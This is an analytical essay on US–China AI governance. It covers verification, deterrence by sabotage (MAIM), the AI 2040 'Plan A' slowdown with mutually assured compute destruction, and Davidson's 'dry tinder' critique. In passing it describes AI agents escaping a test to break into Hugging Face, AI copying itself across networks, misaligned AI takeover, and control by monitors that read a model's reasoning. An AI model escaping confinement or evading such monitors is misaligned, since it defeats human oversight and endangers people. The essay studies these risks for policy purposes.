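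Capabilities are also hard to count. An inspector who finds 1,000 warheads knows roughly what they can destroy, but a count of chips becomes a less reliable measure of AI capability each year as algorithms improve. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Unlike warheads, the chips and models that an AI agreement would limit are also used by hospitals and banks, so every restriction would limit some civilian use, and almost every large data centre could be explained as civilian.

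The most serious difference from nuclear weapons is that AI may act on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be confined to a test. A government could sincerely keep an agreement while one of its AI systems copied itself to another network or trained a successor. Schelling's model of surprise attack can represent this risk, because it includes a chance that a side attacks when it has no reason to. If Washington is 80 per cent sure that Beijing will keep its word, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Chinese AI will break the limit anyway, its confidence that the limit will hold is only 72 per cent. Promises and treaty penalties can increase Washington's trust in Beijing, but the risk of a breach by AI depends on technical control, and the government responsible might be the last to find out. Both governments would want to hear of such a breach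 quickly, so the incident channel they announced in September may prove more useful against runaway AI than against deliberate cheating.

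## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Agreements on inspections and trusted chips would take years to negotiate, and a government frightened by its rival's AI might not wait. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty to begin. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

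### Why a bid for dominance would invite attack

The proposal starts from Katzke and Futerman's warning that an American race to superintelligence could lead rivals to attack the project before it succeeded. Rivals couldn't rely on the leader's promises, because nobody could enforce them once the project had succeeded, and they would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI.

For now, rival governments probably have the means as well as the motive to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the strongest models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to put underground, and that most laboratories have lax security. Each government can see this, so it should expect its own bid for AI dominance to fail and not make one.

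The threatened responses escalate from covert interference in a training run to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and could end in hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The milder responses give the other side time to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved.

They don't expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another, discuss red lines, build data centres away from cities, avoid hardening them against attack, and gradually add inspections.

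The idea of deterrence by sabotage mixes a prediction that states will sabotage one another's projects with a recommendation that they should. Delaney separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Barnett and Scher make a similar prediction in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, which they think may arise by default, countries keep AI capabilities low by attacking dangerous projects, or restrain themselves because they fear attack.

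Proponents cite as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states do attack dangerous research. But North Korea has the bomb anyway, Germany was already at war with its attackers, and neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China in 1964 is a closer match in being a large country that others hesitated to fight. American officials knew it was close to a nuclear test, discussed attacking the site and decided against it.

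### Seeing a project and recognising it

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it, and at least a dozen American laboratories would need watching. Spying could make things worse, since an agent who learns of a rival's progress may also steal its methods.

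Arnold distinguishes false negatives, in which a government misses a real bid, from false positives, in which it attacks an ordinary project. False positives could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 2 per cent of large projects are real bids, and analysts flag 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 projects they would flag 18 real bids and 49 ordinary projects, so about 73 per cent of their alarms would be false. If inspections cut the share of ordinary projects flagged to 0.5 per cent, about 21 per cent of alarms would be false.

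Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would have these dangers with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes measures to reduce them. The first point is fair, but a government that has prepared attacks and announced that it will use them may act on weaker evidence than one that has done neither, so MAIM could also add to these dangers.

The inspections are also hard to get. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Spying might be enough to start the process for very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would reveal much less about what the computers inside are doing.

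### Where the line would be

Abecassis also thinks that drawing the line at fully automated research is too late, because a state might go from there to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect this to take months to years. They add that if those projections are wrong, the same inspections could support an earlier line.

A harder problem is that nobody would cross the line on a particular day, because AI's share of the research could rise a little with each model. It already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. Strategists call this kind of gradual advance salami slicing when a government does it on purpose. Chinese intelligence would have to judge from a distance how far a company had gone, when Anthropic and an outside evaluator apparently can't agree on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic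 acceleration" of research.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which would surely fly its aircraft more boldly near NATO territory if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

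Vagueness works in these cases because a pilot knows roughly when he is approaching a border, and a hacker knows what a blackout is. An American laboratory that let AI do 90 per cent of its research instead of 80 might not know that Beijing had noticed. MAIM therefore needs the talks on red lines. The dialogue that the two governments announced in September would be an obvious place for them, but neither has said that it will discuss sabotage there.

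### How the comparison with nuclear weapons holds up

The name MAIM is a play on MAD, or mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make MAD effective and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant, because their own argument rests on features of AI. The table lists the main differences.

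| | Nuclear MAD | MAIM | The proposers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When states act | after an attack | before a rival's project succeeds | pre-emption is the intended mechanism, as in American action against Iran's nuclear programme |
| What triggers action | a missile launch | a stage of research | automated research is a usable line, and vague lines can deter |
| Warning | radar and satellites | spying, which may fail | inspections can supplement spying |
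| Identifying the attacker | usually possible | often doubtful | the risk of sabotage deters whoever causes it |
| What must survive | weapons for retaliation | the means to reach a rival's project | states should keep projects vulnerable |
| Effect | near-certain devastation | uncertain delay | delay and added cost are still useful |
| Accidents | warheads do not act on their own | AI may escape control | this gives even allies a reason to object |

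The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait during a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose, because a rival that completed a superintelligence could perhaps block any later attack. MAIM therefore lacks crisis stability. Andreas Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to Schelling's two adversaries in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would kill both, but each can raise the risk of one.

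Deterrence by sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in the act that states would punish. Governments treat training a model as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that building superintelligence could come to count as an act of war, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinions might well change, but they would have to change in several governments before the threat was needed. Even then, the targeted data centre would probably also be serving hospitals and banks.

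Two of the proposers' replies are also in some tension. They say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, and also that early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. An engineer whose training run fails for no clear reason may suspect China, a disgruntled colleague or a software bug. The failure would slow the project, but its managers wouldn't learn what they had to stop doing.

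### Would the prospect of sabotage deter anyone?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made one of the earliest objections to this kind of deterrence in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argued that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, because halting it would mean roughly the same loss as having it sabotaged.

Let G be what a government gains if its bid succeeds, and L what it loses if sabotage stops the bid, both compared with never having tried. If d is the probability that sabotage stops it, the bid is unattractive when

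d > G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 0, as the RAND objection implies, no probability short of certainty deters. If L is 1, because the state has wasted some money, d must exceed 91 per cent. If L is 10, because the attacks extend well beyond the project, 50 per cent is enough.

The saboteur has to be both willing and able. If Washington sees a 60 per cent chance that Beijing would attack and a 60 per cent chance that an attack would succeed, d is 36 per cent, and L would have to be about 18 to deter a bid worth 10. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a smaller G and so be easier to deter.

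Abecassis doubts that d can be high. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the two countries often sabotaged each other and both continued, but more slowly. He admits this is a small sample. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, meaning attacks beyond the AI project, which raise L but are more likely to start a war.

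They are also less credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might find it safer to risk American dominance than to launch one. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That objection is weaker if only three or four sites could host the decisive training run, because an attacker could concentrate on those, unless the developer could move the work elsewhere.

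Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to prevent every bid for AI dominance. Sabotage would make a determined state spend money on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods, and show other states what it was doing. This is a weaker claim than the doctrine's name implies, and a more plausible one. An attack that set the United States back six months would erase its lead over China, by the shorter of Amodei's estimates. Whoever then took the lead would have to expect sabotage too.

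Mutual deterrence is harder, though, with countries that have little AI to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. The United States couldn't deter such a war by threatening Russian data centres.

### Vulnerable or resilient

RAND's work in 2026 has mostly moved towards the opposite policy. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first a policy. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, disperse and protect its data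 centres, and prepare society for accidents and attacks.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want resilience to deter conflict without restricting the pace of AI progress. Neither strategy gives a cautious government a way to stop a reckless one.

Both camps can find support in nuclear history. In the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the superpowers agreed to leave their cities largely undefended, while their submarines stayed hidden. MAIM treats data centres like the cities, and the RAND strategists treat them more like the submarines. Data centres resemble both, since much of the civilian economy depends on them and they might also produce a decisive weapon.

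The choice between these policies depends largely on how fast AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, sooner in some fields than others, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. If so, leaving data centres vulnerable would invite needless attacks. If research instead speeds up abruptly, protecting them well would leave rivals with no way to intervene short of war. Mazarr wrote early in 2026, and METR's estimate that Anthropic has since doubled its rate of improvement is some evidence against his view. The estimate doesn't show that faster research would quickly produce weapons, which still have to be tested and manufactured.

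Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage may undermine another aim of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see and disrupt its projects. A commenter defending MAIM counted the theft of model weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. But if Chinese hackers can enter a laboratory, criminals may be able to as well, and stolen weights are easy to copy.

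*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models American and Chinese choices as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and misalignment, improves the prospects for cooperation. Both countries carry out the sabotage in this model, as in Abecassis's war games, whereas successful deterrence would have made it unnecessary.

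### A way to wait

Hendrycks and Khoja offer MAIM as a transitional regime. They hope it will hold off a destabilising race "for some years" until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

Delaney puts the chance that this kind of deterrence would begin at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 39 per cent.

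His figures also give a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to war. The risk of war by mistake also grows over time. If mutual threats carried a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken war each year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent over five years and 33 per cent over twenty. Governments might accept the five-year risk if they thought an unrestrained race more dangerous, but they would be unlikely to accept the twenty-year risk.

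Persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously could raise the risk of preventive attack. According to RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI, such an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. MAIM depends on leaders holding largely the same beliefs. Mazarr saw little sign of these beliefs in either government early this year.

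MAIM could also stop working if projects became too hard to sabotage or to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. Smaller training runs would be worse still, because rivals might see nothing to threaten. They would also undermine a long halt. Suppose a decisive project needs 100,000 chips today, and spies and satellites can reliably find only sites with more than 5,000. Rivals could no longer reliably find such projects after a little over four years if the number of chips needed halved every year, or after about thirteen if it fell by 20 per cent a year.

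The most hopeful successor to MAIM is a verified agreement. Both sides would already gain from better inspection under MAIM, because each could show that its data centres were harmless and so avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that governments are unlikely to accept voluntary halts unless someone can detect and stop violations, and that the capabilities used for deterrence could do both. Force would then back a rule that the parties had accepted. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made a similar proposal in 2023, writing that the signatories of a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

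MIRI's Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can check both, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence. People would wait longer for some of AI's benefits, though, because the regime would prevent advanced AI instead of supervising its development.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a different end-state, a slow intelligence recursion that several governments supervise together and whose benefits they share. They would eventually permit the activity that MAIM exists to deter, once no single state could use it to dominate the others. The supervisors would need voting rules, control of the site and an agreed test of when to proceed, as would the founders of MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI. Governments have the strongest reason to settle these matters while each can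 still find and damage its rivals' projects, which leaves them about four years on the faster of the two assumptions about chips.

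## Agreed limits backed by the mutual destruction of compute

The fullest attempt so far to write down such a settlement is Plan A, which six researchers describe in *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. The project is a small American nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* recommends what governments should do instead. It is written as a year-by-year story because the group believes that most AI policies look less workable once somebody tries to write a detailed scenario in which they succeed.

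Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten sabotage before any agreement exists, which would require each state to find and reach its rival's projects. In Plan A, the United States and China first sign a deal, then build their newest data centres where the other side can destroy them. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

### The slowdown, year by year

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises a scenario in which an American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Without a deal, AI systems would take over all AI research in 2030. Beijing worries about lost jobs, uncontrollable AI, and what Washington would do if it had superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

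The first year's rules are crude so that they are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Developers stop all new training but keep running existing models, and devices in the data centres confirm that nobody is training. Within a year the declarations cover every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia chip). At the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The legal projects therefore have to stay well ahead of anything that much hidden compute could produce. Most other countries then join, and the members become the Consortium.

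Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow research whenever they lack high confidence that it is safe. Companies publish almost all their research, though model weights and customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Progress also has to be reversible, so the Consortium steers developers towards larger training runs, which governments can stop by shutting down data centres, and away from better algorithms, which can't be withdrawn once they are known.

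The United States and China raise the ceiling on capabilities together. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising. Researchers then spend about five years using these systems to work on alignment. Safety during those years depends on control. The AI systems run inside guarded data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them, and people investigate anything suspicious. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is his reason for pausing before anyone builds one.

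The economy would hardly seem to slow down. In the story, output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and by 2038 only 17 per cent of American adults have jobs. Semafor reported that critics who want faster development have attacked the plan anyway, and quoted the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". A citizen's dividend pays each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, so the gap widens from about 38 to 1 to more than 110 to 1. The project calls this a concession to political reality. The payments might satisfy a minimum condition on the incomes of the poorest, but many governments would ask for better terms before they let in inspectors.

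### What public research would change

Plan A relies heavily on publishing the research. According to a METR researcher writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, outside evaluators must now justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public, and companies' lawyers review the answers to their questions. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. If companies published how they train their models, evaluators could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies could point out violations. However, companies would lose most of the value of their secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead.

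Publication also helps anyone running a covert project. A co-author of the plan estimates that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress if companies published everything, and about 7 per cent if researchers worked in sealed facilities. With full publication, the rest of the world would get about 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with almost none if the research were sealed. The plan calls for openness and relies on the shortage of hidden chips to keep covert projects slow.

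### The end-state after 2040

The regime up to 2040 is transitional, and Alexander gives several reasons not to prolong it. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. Given more than a decade, a project using hidden chips might produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms could eventually let a university laboratory do the same. He adds that delay leaves humanity exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the researchers' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

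In 2040 regulators loosen the limits, and people hand more and more institutions and equipment over to AI systems, until they can no longer shut everything down. Alexander describes AI taking over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, while elected or appointed leaders still make policy. A president could change the tax system, but if he ordered a nuclear launch during a coup, the AI would refuse. Countries would choose the values of their own AI systems or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the systems would bargain over any conflicts. This bargaining is close to the trade between moral views that MacAskill favours.

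The handover gives up the reversibility that governed the previous ten years. It would also fail Rost's corrigibility criterion for authorities unless the AI systems accepted correction. Someone therefore has to decide that alignment is good enough for an irreversible step. The plan is far less exact about who makes that decision than about which chip purchases a company must declare.

In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The transitional regime would then become the end-state by default, a role it is badly suited to. One of his co-authors puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years at about 50 per cent. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 7 per cent, and the chance of the slowdown lasting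 thirty years would be one in eight.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The table compares Plan A with other ways the United States could respond. It gives Eli Lifland's estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, for plans begun in early 2029. The third column gives the time between AI that can do all of a programmer's work and AI that could seize control from people. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors assign to each plan happening.

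| Plan | What the United States does | Time for the dangerous stage | Chance that no misaligned AI takes over | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | agrees a verified slowdown with China | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | regulates its own companies and tightens export controls | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
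| C | lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | races at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | halts frontier AI for years, with others | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated | counted with "other" |

In Plan B, the president merges the American laboratories into one project and offers access to countries that join his coalition. Other governments cannot check what the project is doing, and by 2031 he has to choose between handing control to AI and moving closer to war. The paper expresses mixed feelings about this plan, including a worry that a government might carry out its sabotage and skip its safety work. Plan C fails because China insists on verifying any deal, Washington won't admit Chinese inspectors, and the leading company's pause ends when competitors catch up.

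Plan S resembles MIRI's Halt. Plan A's proponents object mainly that Plan S would probably break down before anyone had used the time well, although one of them has said that it might be better than Plan A. Lifland says he isn't at all confident in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. By the proponents' odds, Plan A is one of the least likely plans, and the one Lifland rates worst is the most likely. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

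### Data centres within a rival's reach

In the story, new American data centres go up in Mongolia, which borders China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep working. If the deal collapses, each side loses whatever it has built since the deal and is left with a reserve in "cold storage" that matches what it held before. Kokotajlo says the aim is to restore that earlier balance.

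The arrangement is necessary because Plan A lets compute grow enormously, to a world total of 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, more than 200 times the 2029 figure that the declaration rules imply. Plan A allows the extra chips so that developers can use safer but less efficient designs. Monitors can follow a model that reasons in ordinary words, but not one that reasons in internal codes, which researchers call neuralese. If the readable model needs ten times as much compute to do the same work, developers with a hundred times more compute can use it and still make ten times as much progress. Governments can also guard chips much more easily than ideas.

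The locations were chosen so that an owner could not defend its data centres but could wreck them before leaving. According to the proposal, if the sites were further from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, one side might keep its compute, or nobody might bother to destroy anything.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when both have governments that would bargain over security guarantees and access to technology. Mongolia would be accepting buildings that its much larger neighbour had permission to destroy, and Canada would have to help the United States seize Chinese property. Friedman also doubts that deliberate vulnerability produces stability. This objection depends less on the locations than on how the two governments that could order the destruction would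 behave.

### Dry tinder

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson sets out the most serious objection to the extra compute. He argues that if the deal failed, this compute would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it.

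He takes his numbers from the plan's own supplements. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so it would be about 25 times as fast by 2033 and roughly 600 times as fast by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040.

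The fivefold figure is an estimate that nobody has tested over anything like a 10,000-fold range, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 0.6 days |

Even on the mildest assumption, an explosion in 2040 would last only about three weeks. Any lead would also turn into military power faster than it would today, because the plan's economy would have billions of robots by then.

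Algorithms, as well as compute, could fuel an intelligence explosion. Companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the Consortium bans the dangerous ones, so a list of banned improvements builds up that a defector could adopt almost at once. The number of companies and countries able to start an explosion also grows as more of them catch up. Davidson thinks this makes the pause unstable, since a government that fears a rival's secret explosion has a reason to start its own first.

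The timing rule from arms control requires the other parties to notice a breakout, decide what to do and respond before the cheater finishes. Suppose the breakout takes 15 hours, destroying the data centres takes four, and the leaders need three to decide. The monitors then have eight hours to notice. If they have a 40 per cent chance of noticing in any given hour, they have about a 2 per cent chance of missing it. If the leaders need eight hours to decide, the monitors have only three, and the chance of a miss rises to 22 per cent.

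The response would be harder still with more than two powers. If Europe had caught up, some of its data centres might be within China's reach and others within America's. America would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute, and Davidson points out that China and Europe might break the deal together.

### Who would give the order?

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. A nuclear power threatens retaliation to protect its own cities. The direct equivalent would be the United States leaving Chinese data centres alone because China could destroy American ones. Plan A, however, needs the threat to enforce a rule about research. If one side breaks the rule, the other has to start the destruction and lose its own data centres in return.

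Destroying both sides' new data centres would leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the plan's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. The reserves in cold storage match the shares from before the deal, which are 80, 8 and 12 per cent. If only the reserves were left, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Beijing would therefore weaken its relative position by punishing an American breach, while Washington would strengthen its own by punishing a Chinese one. This makes Washington's threat more believable, and Washington might even be tempted to announce a breach that had not happened. The reserves should help persuade Washington to sign, because it would keep its lead if the deal failed, but they also give Beijing a reason not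 to enforce the deal.

A government would have to put chip factories and robots at risk as well as data centres. A defector whose factories and robots survived could quickly rebuild, so the plan confines them to special economic zones that the rival can destroy. By the 2030s those zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against an order like this one.

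A leader should still give the order if it would prevent something bad enough. If he thinks an AI catastrophe is twenty times as bad as losing the data centres and factories, destroying them is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than five percentage points. A leader who thinks it only twice as bad would need a reduction of more than fifty points. The threat therefore depends on every future president and party leader remaining afraid of uncontrolled AI, and that fear would be hard to sustain over ten years in which AI has behaved well and made people rich.

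Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of the plan, and part of the answer lies in how the destruction would begin. In Hamamoto's account, if the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces try to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China destroys the centres to keep the chips out of American hands. In Mongolia the roles are reversed. Each side then attacks to gain something valuable and destroys only its own property. This is a better incentive than the one Davidson criticises, and fewer people would die than in a bombing campaign.

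Mutual destruction of compute works best when a deal ends openly. After a secret breach, the government that notices must still send troops across a border, knowing that its own data centres will be next. The proposal is stronger if that government expects to lose them anyway. Holding back might not save them, because a defector would probably prepare to destroy its rival's compute.

Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would solve the problem of hesitation, but it would break the pledge of human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks. A false alarm could also destroy much of the world economy within hours.

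A less drastic approach would automate only the first step. A suspected violation could stop the encrypted messages in both directions for three days, leaving the chips idle while the leaders decided whether to destroy them. A false alarm would then mean losing three days of computing. Hospitals and power grids would need exempt chips. The switch would also have to work against a government trying to keep its chips running, which nobody has demonstrated.

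### Hardware first or software first

Davidson proposes instead that governments ban new chips and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Much less compute would accumulate, so a broken deal would be less dangerous.

Destroying compute has two serious drawbacks. With less compute, developers would probably have to move earlier to models that reason in neuralese, which are harder to monitor. Davidson replies that someone will have to learn to align such models eventually. The second drawback is that better software, unlike chips, would leak to covert projects. He suggests stronger information security, and algorithms that work only at a scale covert projects can't reach.

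He isn't sure which method is safer, but he argues for starting with software because it is easier to change course. If neuralese models turn out to be impossible to trust, governments can allow more chips, although building them will take time. If they start with hardware and then find that they can't detect and stop a violation quickly enough, they will have to persuade everyone to demolish data centres and factories worth trillions of dollars.

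A rough calculation shows how strong this consideration is. Let h be the probability that hardware scaling turns out to be the better method. Let S be the cost of switching from software to hardware, and H the cost of switching from hardware to software. Starting with software has the lower expected switching cost when

h < H / (H + S)

If demolishing the chips costs four times as much as adding them later, governments should start with software unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that hardware is better. This rule leaves out the risks of the first few years, before anyone has learned which method is safer. If early neuralese models are very dangerous, accounting for those risks could favour starting with hardware.

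The plan also relies on reversibility but reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that governments can destroy a data centre but nobody can take back a published algorithm. Davidson replies that governments could destroy the data centre but won't want to, so the disagreement is mostly about politics. We would learn more about it from an early exercise in which both governments actually disabled some new chips than from further modelling.

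A more radical way to limit compute would be to dismantle chip factories and the machines that supply them. Supporters think rebuilding might take ten to twenty years, which would leave time to negotiate a new deal if the first one broke down. One of the plan's authors thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many.

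### How much a broken deal matters

In his own published estimates, another author gives a 95 per cent chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well. He gives 50 per cent for a naive slowdown, with the same strict limits on compute for everyone and no exemption for safety research, and 20 per cent for no slowdown. He also gives about a 20 per cent chance that within ten years a covert project overtakes the projects under the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to react. He considers a breakdown of the deal a bigger danger than a covert project because it is much more likely and only slightly less harmful.

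His 95 per cent and Lifland's 42 are estimates of different things. Lifland's is his median over the ways governments might carry out the plan, some of which would go badly. If breakdown and a covert project are independent risks of 50 and 20 per cent, the chance of avoiding both is 40 per cent, and 95 per cent of 40 is 38, close to Lifland's figure. All these numbers are the judgements of people who wrote the plan.

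Whether Plan A is worth the risk of dry tinder depends heavily on what would happen without it. The table assumes that half of all deals break and that a deal that holds leads to a good outcome 95 per cent of the time. It shows how likely a good outcome must be after a broken deal for Plan A to do at least as well as racing.

| Chance that racing ends well | Chance needed that a broken deal ends well |
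|---|---|
| 20% | any |
| 50% | at least 5% |
| 70% | at least 45% |
| 90% | at least 85% |

Someone as worried as the author who gave the 20 per cent figure should accept Plan A even if every broken deal ended in disaster. Someone who thinks racing has a 90 per cent chance of ending well should accept it only if a broken deal would be almost as safe as racing, which Davidson's calculation makes hard to believe. Davidson's own view lies between these two. He is sympathetic to the plan and thinks it lowers the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

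He does take the risk of Chinese dominance seriously. Plan A brings China close to the United States in compute, and public research removes most of the American lead in algorithms. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be much better placed to win than it is today, and he thinks its victory would probably mean a single dictator of the whole world. He would like a version of the plan that does more to preserve the present balance, though enforced parity is much of what Beijing would gain by signing.

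### What inspectors cannot settle

Inspectors can count chips and confirm that a data centre isn't training a model, but they can't decide whether a safety case (a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to build or use) is correct. In some of the plan's failure scenarios, the monitoring works but people misjudge the results. For example, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or officials underestimate a danger because they want their own project to succeed. Public research helps because outside scientists can contradict a regulator, but they can't make the regulator act.

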